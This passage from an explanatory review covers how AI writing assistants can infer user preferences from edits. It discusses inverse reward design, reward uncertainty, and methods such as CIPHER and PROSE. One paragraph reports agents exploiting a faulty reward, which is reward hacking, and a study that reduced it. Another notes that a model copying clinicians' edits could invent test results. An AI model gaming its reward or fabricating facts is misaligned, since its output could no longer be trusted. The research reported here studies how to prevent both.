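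The classifier version was much harder for every robot. On a map with several patches of lava, the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one of them as the target. Sorting the terrain into categories also discarded the information that lava was unlike anything in training. This loss matters for writing assistants, which often reduce an email to a few labels, such as "work" and "personal", before deciding which preferences apply.

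No real person played Alice in these tests. The researchers drew the proxy at random in two versions and set it themselves in the other two, with 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The results therefore show that the method works if its assumption about designers is right, but not whether real designers behave that way.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot still needs a rule for choosing a path given the posterior. It could choose the path with the highest average reward, but this is the same as planning with the average weights, so the spread of the posterior wouldn't affect its choice. Suppose the true reward for each patch of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and each step subtracts one point. The short route takes six steps and crosses two patches, while the detour takes ten steps and avoids the lava.

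| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, just as the literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robots plan for the worst case instead. Each robot drew a sample of rewards from the posterior, scored each path by the reward in the sample least favourable to that path, and took the path with the highest score, which here is the detour.

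The robot can pick the least favourable reward once for the whole path or separately at every step. Picking at every step is more cautious, because the robot can combine one reward's penalty for lava with another's penalty for grass. The robot also avoided lava much better this way in a preliminary comparison. The researchers think this was because it had only a limited sample of rewards. Picking at every step required only that, for each terrain, at least one reward in the sample penalized it, while picking once for the whole path required a single reward that captured the worst case for every terrain.

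The same table shows the downside of caution. If the unfamiliar terrain turns out to be worth 10 points, the robot gives up 24 by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

How much caution is worthwhile depends partly on how hard the agent pursues its reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because it takes competence to reach extreme outcomes. The designer could prevent the catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want, or by limiting the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the outcome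 is both safe and valuable. An email assistant has far less at stake, but the pattern is similar. An assistant that leans slightly towards short bullet points will write acceptable emails to almost anyone, but if it pushes the rule as far as it can, it will send a colleague three bullets of two words each.

### A saved rule as a proxy

Applying inverse reward design to edits is an analogy, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not study writing. The saved rule "use short bullet points" corresponds to the proxy reward, and the emails it came from correspond to the training environment. The analogy is closest if Mara types the rule herself after seeing a few drafts. If the assistant wrote the rule from her edits, nobody chose it for the emails it would produce, so the likelihood formula applies only loosely. In both cases, the rule has been shown to work only on emails like the ones it came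 from.

Lavaland's first two versions correspond roughly to the two errors. Brevity and bullets that always appear together are like two sensors that always agree, and an assistant that relies on only one risks a wrong-feature error. A condolence note is more like lava, because the training environment contained nothing like it, so applying the rule there risks a wrong-scope error.

Suppose brevity and bullets always occurred together in Mara's edited emails, so the assistant gives each a 0.5 probability of being what she values. It now has two drafts of a new email. Draft A is very short but mostly in sentences, so it scores 1 on brevity and 0.3 on bullets. Draft B is a bit longer with more bullets, and it scores 0.6 on both.

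| Draft | If she values brevity | If she values bullets | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An assistant that maximises the average picks A, and one that plans for the worst case picks B, a compromise that is never very good. If Mara reads every draft before sending it, she can fix a poor one in a minute or two, so the average seems the better guide. Draft B makes more sense when a bad email would be hard to take back.

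Planning for the worst case also ignores how likely each explanation is. Suppose later edits make the assistant 99% sure that Mara values brevity. The average for A rises to 0.993, but its worst case is still 0.3, so the cautious assistant keeps choosing B. In practice the assistant would work from a sample of explanations, so its choice would depend on luck. If it drew 50 from the posterior, there would be about a 40% chance of drawing the bullets explanation at least once and choosing B; otherwise it would choose A.

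### Where zero is

Hadfield-Menell traces a subtler difficulty to the fact that rewards are relative. Suppose the assistant subtracts 0.7 from every brevity score, perhaps because it now measures length against a different standard. Draft A then scores 0.3 on brevity and B scores −0.1. A is still ahead by 0.4 if Mara values brevity, and B is still ahead by 0.3 if she values bullets. Nothing about the drafts or Mara has changed, but the worst case is now 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so the cautious assistant switches to A. The subtraction doesn't affect the comparison of averages, where A stays ahead by 0.05.

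To get a meaningful worst case, the assistant has to score the drafts against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the robot's starting position, its typical behaviour in training, and the other paths it could take. For Mara's email, rough equivalents are the assistant's usual long draft in paragraphs (0 on both features), the emails behind the rule (1 on both), and the better of the two drafts under each explanation.

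| Scores relative to | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual draft | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |
| The emails behind the rule | −0.7 | −0.4 | B |
| The better draft under each explanation | −0.3 | −0.4 | A |

When each draft is scored relative to the better one, the scores measure how much Mara would lose by getting the wrong draft. She would lose more from B if she values brevity than from A if she values bullets, so caution now favours A. In Lavaland, comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. The researchers expect the best reference point to vary with the situation, so a developer who tells an assistant to "play it safe" also has to choose a reference point.

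### What the learner has to know already

Inverse reward design requires the robot to know a lot in advance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the method so that the robot can ask the designer questions, lists the proxy reward, all the proxies the designer could have chosen, and how a robot would behave under each. The robot must also know the training environment.

A writing assistant can easily lose track of the training environment. If it saves "use short bullet points" and discards the edit records, it can't later check whether all the emails went to one manager. Keeping a note of where each rule came from would solve this part of the problem. But Mara may have had a wider setting in mind than the records show. If she typed the rule while thinking of all her work email, an assistant that used it only for her manager would be applying it too narrowly, and she would have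 to repeat herself for every new reader.

Inverse reward design also requires the true reward to be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if they had described Lavaland's terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would have matched what Alice wanted. Likewise, no combination of brevity and bullets can express a rule against putting client details in emails. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because even the worst of the rewards considered may not depend on what matters.

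A long list of possible causes can hide the fact that the true one is missing, as the robot studies showed, and an unlimited list can make learning impossible. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that sees examples of good and bad responses and must then pick a good one from several new candidates. They too assume that the true reward is on the learner's list. They prove that learning is possible exactly when a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which, whichever response in each pair is labeled good and the other bad, some reward on the list agrees with all the labels. If there is no largest number, no fixed number of examples guarantees success. An assistant that can invent a preference to explain any pattern of edits would be in this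 position.

Like the formula for corrections, the method also has trouble with systematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left biased errors and studies with real people for later work.

### A separate instruction for each setting

Some of that evidence came a year later. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration, which is that changing a reward to fix a robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. They let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, which has to work only there. The robot then treats all the proxies as evidence about one true reward:

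P(w | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

Multiplying the terms assumes that the designer wrote each proxy independently. The robot plans with the average of the resulting posterior, not the worst case.

They tested the method with people who set the weights of a reward using sliders. Thirty did this for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person wrote a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time. In new environments, the robot's loss compared with the best possible behaviour was 69.8% lower. People also rated writing separate rewards 84.6% higher for ease of use.

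The grid-world study also gives some support to inverse reward design. When the researchers treated the single reward as evidence instead of following it literally, the robot did better in new environments, though not as well as with separate rewards. As in many robot studies, participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

Further experiments showed when dividing the work helps. With five kinds of terrain, separate rewards did better when each environment contained three or four kinds. They made little difference when each contained only two, because the trade-offs were trivial, or all five, because people had to consider every kind each time. Separate rewards saved significant time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Environments in which few rewards would produce the right path tended to take people longer,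 but were more informative, because a reward that worked there was more likely to be close to the true one.

Mara could do something similar by giving her assistant one rule per reader, since each rule would only have to suit that reader. Suppose her rule is "short bullet points" for her manager and "short paragraphs" for clients. After the first rule, brevity and bullets are still equally likely to be what she wants. If clients could just as well have received bullets, the second rule raises the probability of brevity to 88%, by the same calculation as for an edit that produces a short email in paragraphs.

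But Ratner and colleagues assume that a single true reward underlies all the proxies. If Mara wants brevity for her manager and warmth for her friends, an assistant that multiplies the evidence together will produce a blend that suits neither. It can avoid this only if its features include who the reader is, so that a single reward can include different wishes for different people.

### Caution about rewards in language models

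Recent work on language models has adopted the caution of inverse reward design more than its use of the setting an instruction was written for. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, cites the method directly. More often, researchers train several reward models on people's comparisons and treat disagreement among the models as a warning.

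*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance, which measures how far the scores spread. In the third method, a larger multiple makes the assistant more cautious. For Mara's two drafts, with scores relative to the usual draft, the variance is 0.1225 for A and zero for B. The assistant would choose A if the multiple were below about 0.41 and B if it were above, but the formula doesn't determine which multiple is right for her.

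Researchers have used both kinds of caution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a language model on the lowest of several reward estimates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged, has it write several responses, and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The second method would be easy to add to an assistant that already writes more than one draft.

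Judging each response by its lowest score can fail completely if responses count as simply good or bad. If draft A is good only for someone who values brevity and draft B only for someone who values bullets, both have a lowest score of zero, and the assistant has no basis for choosing between them. Hanneke and colleagues handle such responses by training a learner to compare two at a time, then running a tournament among the candidates, which always produces a winner.

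The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also tries to avoid excessive caution. It reduces a reward where the agent's estimates disagree or where the people who labelled the data disagreed, and leaves it mostly unchanged elsewhere. It cut the number of times that agents exploited a faulty reward by up to 93.6%. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with labels from simulated people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for language.

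Singha assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates disagree, and any method that relies on disagreement needs a similar assumption. That assumption can fail for Mara's emails. If the assistant trains five reward models on emails to her manager, all five may credit bullets, because they learned from the same data and bullets were easy to detect. They will then agree on bullets for a condolence note too, and the assistant will see no reason for caution. With inverse reward design, the assistant would consider which other rewards could have produced the same emails, including any that none of the five models learned.

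A language model may be able to use common sense, without any formulas, to work out what a rule was for, and still not act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six language models on messages whose senders wanted recognition, not advice. The sender's intent could be read from the models' internal activity even when the message never stated it, but by default the replies respected that intent only about 65% of the time. The rest offered unrequested feedback. Similarly, Mara's assistant could have enough information to tell that her rule was meant for her manager and still put the condolence note in bullet points.

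## Inferring written preferences from edits with a language model

A language model can also write the rules itself. An assistant can show a model the draft Mara received and the version she sent, ask what she seems to prefer, and add the answer, such as "concise, with bullet points", to the prompt for her next email. Gao and colleagues designed PRELUDE and CIPHER around this idea. Unlike Misra and colleagues, who trained a model on edits, they leave the model unchanged, because training a separate copy for every user would be expensive and could undo the effects of safety testing. Mara can also read a written preference and correct it.

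With written preferences, nobody has to choose a list of features in advance. But the assistant may get no warning when the real reason is missing, a drawback that Bobu and colleagues described for long lists of features.

### How CIPHER works

In each round of PRELUDE, the user provides a context, such as an article to summarize, and the assistant infers a preference from past rounds and writes a draft. The user then edits the draft. The assistant's goal is to keep the total edit distance between its drafts and the edited versions low over all the rounds, including the early ones, when it has few past edits to learn from.

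CIPHER handles a round in six steps:

1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar past contexts, either one or five of them.
2. It looks up the preference stored with each of those contexts. If there are several, a language model merges them into a short phrase that covers the most common ones.
3. The model writes a draft using the context and the phrase.
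4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit is very small, CIPHER keeps the phrase it used. Otherwise, it shows the model the draft and the edited version and asks which preference best explains the change.
6. It stores the resulting phrase with the numbers for the context.

Step 5 has this exception because a model that has to explain a tiny edit would infer that the user has no preference. The user may instead have left the draft alone because the phrase was right.

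In step 5, Gao and colleagues ask the model for the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", and only for preferences that are widely used. This wording doesn't let the model answer that a paragraph was wrong or that Mara was in a hurry, so CIPHER's observation model in effect treats every large edit as a matter of taste.

Suppose Mara wants her emails to her manager to be brief and doesn't mind bullets. Her assistant uses CIPHER and retrieves one past context at a time.

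| Email | Phrase in the prompt | What Mara does | Phrase stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| To her manager | None | Cuts it to 90 words in bullets | Concise, bullet points |
| To her manager | Concise, bullet points | Sends it unchanged | Concise, bullet points |
| Condolence note to a colleague | Concise, bullet points | Rewrites it in warm paragraphs | Warm, full sentences |
| Condolence note to another colleague | Warm, full sentences | Sends it unchanged | Warm, full sentences |

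The assistant makes a wrong-scope error in the third email because its memory has no closer match for a condolence note. Mara's rewrite adds one, so the assistant gets the next note right. The wrong-feature error lasts longer because Mara has no reason to remove the bullets from her manager's emails, and each time she leaves them in, CIPHER stores "bullet points" again.

### The cost of one preference for every document

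Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summaries and 200 rounds of emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, whose preference depended on the type of document. For example, the user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children, encyclopedia pages in brief bullet points, and movie reviews as questions and answers. There were five types of document to summarize and four types of email. Each type appeared equally often, in mixed order, and the assistant did not know which type it had.

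The researchers compared CIPHER with several other methods. Two of these inferred a single preference and used it for every document. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
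| One preference, inferred again each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On summaries, learning a single preference for every document was worse than learning nothing. Even when the assistant drew on every past edit, the user changed about 290 tokens per summary, compared with 241 for an assistant that learned nothing and 165 for CIPHER. Gao and colleagues suggest that a learned preference pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by default, so a wrong preference leads to more editing. For example, a user who wants notes has to edit a fairy tale far more than a plain summary.

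Results for the preference learned from the first five edits also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17,466 tokens. We would expect this if the results depended on which documents came first.

The researchers also measured how often an inferred phrase was closer in meaning to the true preference for its document's type than to the preference for any other type. On summaries, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two methods with a single preference were right 22% and 23% of the time, and the versions of CIPHER were right between 48% and 57% of the time. CIPHER therefore did much better than chance but still matched the wrong type of document about half the time.

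On emails, a single preference did reduce editing, by 14% or 21% depending on the method. This is probably because the user's preferences for different emails were more alike, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that they overlap considerably. If Mara wrote to everyone in much the same way, an assistant could ignore who she was writing to and do little harm.

CIPHER reduced editing by 73% on emails and 32% on summaries, but the email result is harder to interpret. When CIPHER looked for similar documents to summarize, 66% to 82% of those it found were of the right type. For emails, only 25% to 27% were, and picking at random would give 25%. CIPHER therefore can't have reduced editing by finding emails of the same type. It may have done so because a model infers a preference better from one edit than from a long list of them. The accuracy of its phrases for emails, between 0.36 and 0.49,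 is also puzzling, because phrases unrelated to the type of email should match it only about a quarter of the time. The summaries are therefore better evidence that applying each preference only in its own setting helps.

Users may also want different styles for texts with similar content. For an encyclopedia page on a topic close to news or film, CIPHER sometimes retrieved preferences for news articles or movie reviews. Mara's emails to her manager and to a client about the same project would have similar content, but she may want them written very differently. An assistant could tell them apart if it also stored who each email was for.

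### A wrong feature that lasted

CIPHER also made wrong-feature errors. For abstracts of scientific papers, the simulated user wanted simple, inquisitive text in the style of a tweet, with skillful foreshadowing and emojis. It did not ask for bullet points, which it wanted only for encyclopedia pages. Gao and colleagues published three phrases that CIPHER had learned for abstracts, sampled at random from the beginning, middle and end of a run. Each described a concise, conversational style, with these further features:

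| Round | Bullet points | Emojis | Whimsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 111 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 193 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three phrases include bullet points. By round 193, the user had seen nearly 40 drafts based on abstracts, and CIPHER still hadn't dropped the bullet points. They may have come from encyclopedia pages that CIPHER retrieved by mistake, or from a poor explanation of an early edit. Three phrases are too few to show how common such errors were.

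Mistaken preferences could have lasted once CIPHER inferred them. If the user accepted a bulleted draft because it was otherwise fine, CIPHER would have stored the same phrase again. When merging phrases, the model keeps the most common preferences, so one that appears in several phrases is likely to survive. Gao and colleagues also tell the model that all the retrieved preferences are "successfully being used", though some are guesses that CIPHER made after a heavy edit and never tried.

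Other mistakes did disappear. In round 19, the phrase for encyclopedia pages included a question-and-answer style, which the user wanted only for movie reviews. The phrases sampled in rounds 124 and 197 no longer included it. Perhaps questions were easier to notice in a page of notes than bullets were in a tweet.

The researchers also examined CIPHER's failures by hand. Most often, the model failed when explaining an edit, and the feature it missed most was brevity or short sentences. For news articles, it tended to infer that the user liked whimsical writing. Merging also caused errors by making preferences vaguer. When some of the retrieved phrases mentioned a second-person narrative and others only a narrative, the merged phrase often lost the second person. Both weaknesses would affect Mara, since the model could easily detect her bullets but miss the shorter length she wanted.

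### Redrafting and checking with PROSE

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed PROSE to infer preferences more precisely. It learns from texts that users write on their own, so the assistant's draft doesn't influence them. But its two safeguards could also work with edits.

The first safeguard is to test each description. The model writes a draft from its current description, compares the draft with the user's text, and changes the description to reduce the differences. It repeats these steps until the draft matches the user's text, the description stops changing, or it has made five attempts.

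Suppose the model's first description of Mara's preferences is "use bullet points". Its next draft has 200 words of bullets, but Mara's email has only 90 words, so the model adds "keep it short". An assistant that explained the edit once without testing its explanation would have missed this. But redrafting won't necessarily remove "use bullet points" from the description, because Mara's email does contain bullets and a draft with them looks more like hers.

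The second safeguard is a consistency check. PROSE splits the descriptions into parts, such as "use emojis", and compares each part with relevant texts the user wrote earlier. A language model scores each comparison from −2 (the text strongly contradicts the preference) to 2 (the text strongly confirms it). PROSE drops any part whose average score falls below a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model. The table gives an invented example with three of Mara's earlier emails and a threshold of 0.5.

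| Part of the description | First email | Second email | Third email | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it short | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Keep |
| Use bullet points | 2 | −2 | −1 | −0.33 | Drop |
| Mention the budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |
| Put the request last | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME with four language models. Each model had five texts per simulated user to learn from. A language model scored how well the assistant's writing followed each of the user's true preferences. In the percentages below, 0% is the score of an assistant with no preferences in its prompt, and 100% is the score of one with the true preferences.

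| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, retrieving one past context | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 61% |
| PROSE, describing the user's text without a draft | 58% |
| PROSE, with one comparison to a draft | 62% |
| PROSE, with repeated comparisons to the same draft | 70% |
| PROSE, with new drafts but no consistency check | 71% |
| Full PROSE | 73% |

The researchers report that PROSE improved on CIPHER by 33%, meaning 33 points on this scale. Better prompts for CIPHER's approach alone account for 21 of those points, and the new steps account for the other 12. Within PROSE, the whole process of repeated comparison and redrafting added nearly 15 points over describing the user's text without a draft, and the consistency check added less than 2.

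The gain from the check was small partly because what it removed had little effect on the writing. Some of it was general advice, such as "be concise and direct", which the models tended to follow anyway. The rest was details that suited only one text, such as "include personal details about characters", which the models ignored when they didn't apply. Removing these did make the descriptions shorter, and Mara would have fewer false statements about herself to correct.

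### What the consistency check cannot catch

The check can show that a feature appears in several of the user's texts, but not that the user cares about it. In the invented example, "put the request last" gets a perfect score even if Mara has never thought about where the request goes. If every email she had sent to her manager contained bullets, "use bullet points" would get a perfect score too.

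For posts from a chat forum, PROSE wrongly inferred that the user wanted a "focus on emotional impact", and this stayed in its description of the user's preferences through all five rounds of redrafting. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the inference was related to the content of many of the posts. Since those posts share emotional content, comparing them is unlikely to expose the mistake.

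The check can also discard correct preferences, depending on which emails the assistant retrieves. Suppose Mara wants bullets in emails to her manager but never in emails to friends, and the assistant checks "use bullet points" against two emails to her manager and two to friends. The scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2 average to zero, so PROSE drops the preference even though it is right for her manager. If the assistant retrieved only emails to her manager, it would keep the preference but have no evidence of where it stops applying.

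A preference can also fail because of one inaccurate word. PROSE inferred that one user wanted rhetorical questions "sparingly". The user did want them, but used them more often than that, so the check discarded the whole preference. Removing only "sparingly" might have been better.

### Written preferences and examples in the prompt

The assistant could put some of Mara's past edits or emails in its prompt for the model to imitate, instead of describing what she wants. Which approach works better depends heavily on the examples.

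In its own tests, CIPHER clearly did better than giving the model past edits as examples. Seven people also judged summaries from the two methods by a preference the researchers had assigned, and favoured CIPHER's in 73.3% of 15 pairs. In the PLUME tests, however, giving the model examples scored 84%, ahead of PROSE at 73% and far ahead of CIPHER at 40%. One likely reason is that PLUME's examples were texts the user had written alone, so the model could copy their style. In CIPHER's tests, where the examples were pairs of drafts and edits, the model had to work out what had changed before it could imitate the user.

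Examples were best at conveying a strong overall format, such as a tweet. PROSE tended to list only some of the format's features, such as emojis and one or two hashtags, but it was better at conveying subtle tone, such as being sharply critical. PROSE also improved more with better language models, and with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, it performed as well as examples.

Using both PROSE's description and the examples raised the score to 88%. Sixteen people compared some of the resulting texts with texts written from examples alone, and preferred the ones written from both 69.4% of the time. Adding the description improved emails with all four models, but it improved summaries only with GPT-4o and made them slightly worse with the other three. A weaker model may write a description that distracts from good examples.

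*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) also combines four of the author's texts with a structured profile, which has fields for features such as sentence length, hedging and formatting. A model revises a draft to match both without changing the facts, scores the result against the author's texts, and revises it again.

Results with text from real people are less clear-cut. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write rules for a larger one. To create the training rules, they had the larger model compare its default draft with what a person had written. The texts included emails from employees of the energy company Enron, product reviews and magazine articles. They then compared text generated with the small model's rules to text generated with examples in the prompt. A language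 model judged the text generated with rules closer to the person's own 62.0% of the time, and human judges did so 73.4% of the time.

Shashidhar and colleagues also trained a version on rules inferred from the person's text without comparing it to a default draft. The language model chose the version that used drafts 63.4% of the time, but people chose it only 52.0%. In PROSE's tests, a single comparison with a draft likewise added only about 4 points. The draft seems to help less than one might expect, at least until the model can test its description by redrafting.

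Gröner and Chiou compared written preferences with past edits, first on simulated users and then on 30 people. In the simulation, both methods improved the summaries after a single edit but not after that. Among the people, past edits brought no significant improvement. Written preferences did, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. The researchers concluded that neither method had shown a benefit. One problem was that the model's notes on shortened summaries didn't include lengths, so it had no target length for the next one. An assistant would learn more from Mara's edit by noting that she cut 200 words to 90.

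Written preferences have a clear advantage over a long, unsorted history. *Leto* (2026) used conversations in which users had stated a preference earlier. When the model had the full conversation in its prompt, it followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases. With a short written profile, the preference reached the prompt in 84% of cases, and the model followed it in 64% of those. The test shows that having the evidence in the prompt is not enough to make the model follow a preference. It doesn't show how well a profile inferred from edits would do, because these users had stated their preferences.

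A short description also takes fewer tokens to use than past examples. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER's best version for summaries used about 300,000 tokens, compared with 800,000 when each prompt included five past edits and 150,000 with no learning. For emails, a similar version used 209,000 tokens, compared with 1,212,000 for past edits. When the assistant writes, PROSE's descriptions need about a tenth as many prompt tokens as examples do. But with redrafting and checking, PROSE uses about six times as many tokens as it would if it explained the user's text only once, so the number of tokens saved depends on how often the assistant updates its description.

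### Whether the user can correct them

The main advantage of written preferences should be that they are easier to correct. If the assistant imitates ten old emails, Mara can remove an email but can't tell the assistant to copy the brevity and ignore the bullets. With a written preference, she can delete "bullet points" and leave "concise".

Deleting a mistaken preference is harder in CIPHER, which stores a separate phrase for every context. "Bullet points" could appear in dozens of entries, and deleting one would leave the others. CIPHER also never revises or removes old phrases itself, so a mistaken one can still be retrieved. Even if Mara deleted every "bullet points" entry, the model could infer the same preference from her next edit.

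*Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a memory that deals with this directly. Once a user rejects a preference, the system can't add it again automatically. The user's current request overrides any stored preference, and stated preferences override inferred ones. An optional learning process adds an inferred preference only when the evidence for it is consistent across several sessions. That last rule has the same weakness as PROSE's check, because sessions that all involve Mara's manager can be consistent about bullets. But since the system can't automatically restore a rejected preference, she would have to correct the mistake only once.

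Small changes in wording can also affect the drafts unexpectedly. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the parts of each description by length instead of leaving them in the model's order, performance fell by 11%. Mara might tidy up her list of preferences and get worse emails. Her approval doesn't guarantee an improvement either, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found with movie tastes.

### Sorting edits before learning from them

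Several newer methods try to separate the reasons for an edit before storing anything. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for coordinating with other people. When a user edits one of its emails, a language model first decides whether the change concerns format and style. If the user only corrected a date, the assistant learns nothing from the edit. If the change was stylistic, the model records what the user did and at what stage of the task, such as replacing "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first asking someone about available dates. This is closer to a record of the edit itself than CIPHER's general phrase is. It leaves open whether the user prefers "Thanks," everywhere, which a later edit could help settle.

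*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses a rare kind of data, real edits to drafts written by AI. In the 30,000 medical encounters it examines, a language model drafted part of the clinician's notes and the clinician then edited them. The paper estimates that in more than 45% of the edited notes, clinicians had added information that wasn't available to the model, such as a recent test result. A model that learned to copy such edits could start making up test results.

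As a remedy, the researchers use a language model to split each edit into "atomic" edits, the smallest changes that each have a single intention behind them. The language model also sorts them by whether they change medical content, whether the model's input supports them, and whether they reflect general needs or one clinician's taste. The researchers then undo the unsuitable edits and train on what remains.

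Because the real notes were private, they tested this on hospital records with simulated edits, modelled on clinicians' summaries. A panel of nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found them all reasonable. Training on every edit brought the model's summaries closer to the clinicians' but added more unsupported claims. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported claims.

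Jeong and colleagues wanted a better model for all clinicians, so they filtered out personal taste. Mara's assistant would need to keep her taste and set aside corrections of fact. The splitting step is also more of a problem in her case, because the model has to know the intentions behind an edit to divide it by intention, and the assistant is still trying to find those out. If it treats Mara's bullets and cuts as two atomic edits, it assumes that she wanted both, and if it treats them as one, it still has to decide which she wanted.

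Other methods revise or limit a preference after the assistant has inferred it. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) introduces PREFINE, a method for assistants that operate software on a user's behalf. After each session, a model uses its earlier memory and the assistant's actions to propose a new hypothesis about what the user wants. With this method, Mara's assistant could replace "likes bullet points" with "wants short emails" after seeing her trim a bulleted draft, instead of storing both.

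*HabitusMem* (2026) gives each stored preference a separate field for its scope, since a preference can be valid without applying to the current situation. In one test, a user who had said they liked jasmine tea later bought some as a birthday gift. All ten of the resulting memories correctly recorded that the tea was for the user's sister. But the user had mentioned the sister, whereas Mara's edits don't show whom a preference is for. The field also doesn't ensure that the assistant will apply the recorded scope when it writes.

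*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems for personal assistants on how each of four users liked to receive help. Systems that searched a store of past information were no better at choosing the right preference than an assistant with no memory, and sometimes failed to retrieve a preference they had stored. A system that saved its memory in files chose better and kept up better with changes, but it still applied preferences in settings where they didn't belong.

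## Deciding whether to apply a preference, hold back or ask

An assistant that has learned a preference still has to decide whether the preference suits the next email. It can apply the preference, hold back and write its usual draft, or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the preference is to fit and how bad each mistake would be for the user.

### The cost of each choice

Mara is now writing to a friend. Her assistant gives probability p to her wanting all her text short, and 1 − p to her wanting only text for her manager short, in which case her friend should get the usual long draft. Suppose a wrong short draft takes her 4 units of effort to fix, because she has to write the missing text, while a wrong long draft takes 2, because she only has to delete some. Answering a question takes her 0.5 and tells the assistant which draft she wants.

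The expected cost is 4 × (1 − p) for a short draft and 2 × p for a long one.

| p | Short draft | Long draft | Question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3.28 | 0.36 | 0.50 | Hold back |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.50 | Apply the preference |

Asking is best when p is between 0.25 and 0.875. Below that range the assistant should write the long draft, and above it the short one. In the earlier calculation, p fell to 0.18 after Mara left one long email to a friend unedited, so the assistant should now write a long draft without asking.

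If the assistant couldn't ask, it should write a short draft only when p is above two-thirds, because wrongly applying the preference would be twice as bad as wrongly leaving it out. At 0.6, it should hold the preference back even though it probably fits.

The range in which asking is best depends on how long the drafts take to fix. If Mara could fix either kind of draft in half the time, asking would be best only between 0.5 and 0.75. If the drafts take the original time to fix but her answer is wrong one time in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.41 and 0.82.

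*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this way of thinking about questions to Horvitz's principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which people and software share control of a task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cites a classic analysis that compares the expected value of doing nothing, starting a dialogue and acting automatically. People may make a similar comparison when deciding whether to ask a question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do if they knew everything. Uncertainty should then matter most when mistakes have serious consequences.

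*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also considers that the user may correct the assistant after it acts. Its method, REVOIR, simulates the benefit of asking a question before acting and compares it with acting at once. If the user can easily fix a mistake, acting at once is often better, and the assistant can also learn from the correction. On ambiguous questions and household tasks, REVOIR did better than the alternatives tested while asking fewer questions.

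How much a question burdens the user also varies from moment to moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent that finds missing information itself leaves the person free to help with something else, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. Mara's assistant could therefore look through her old emails to this friend before interrupting her.

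### Choosing the most informative evidence

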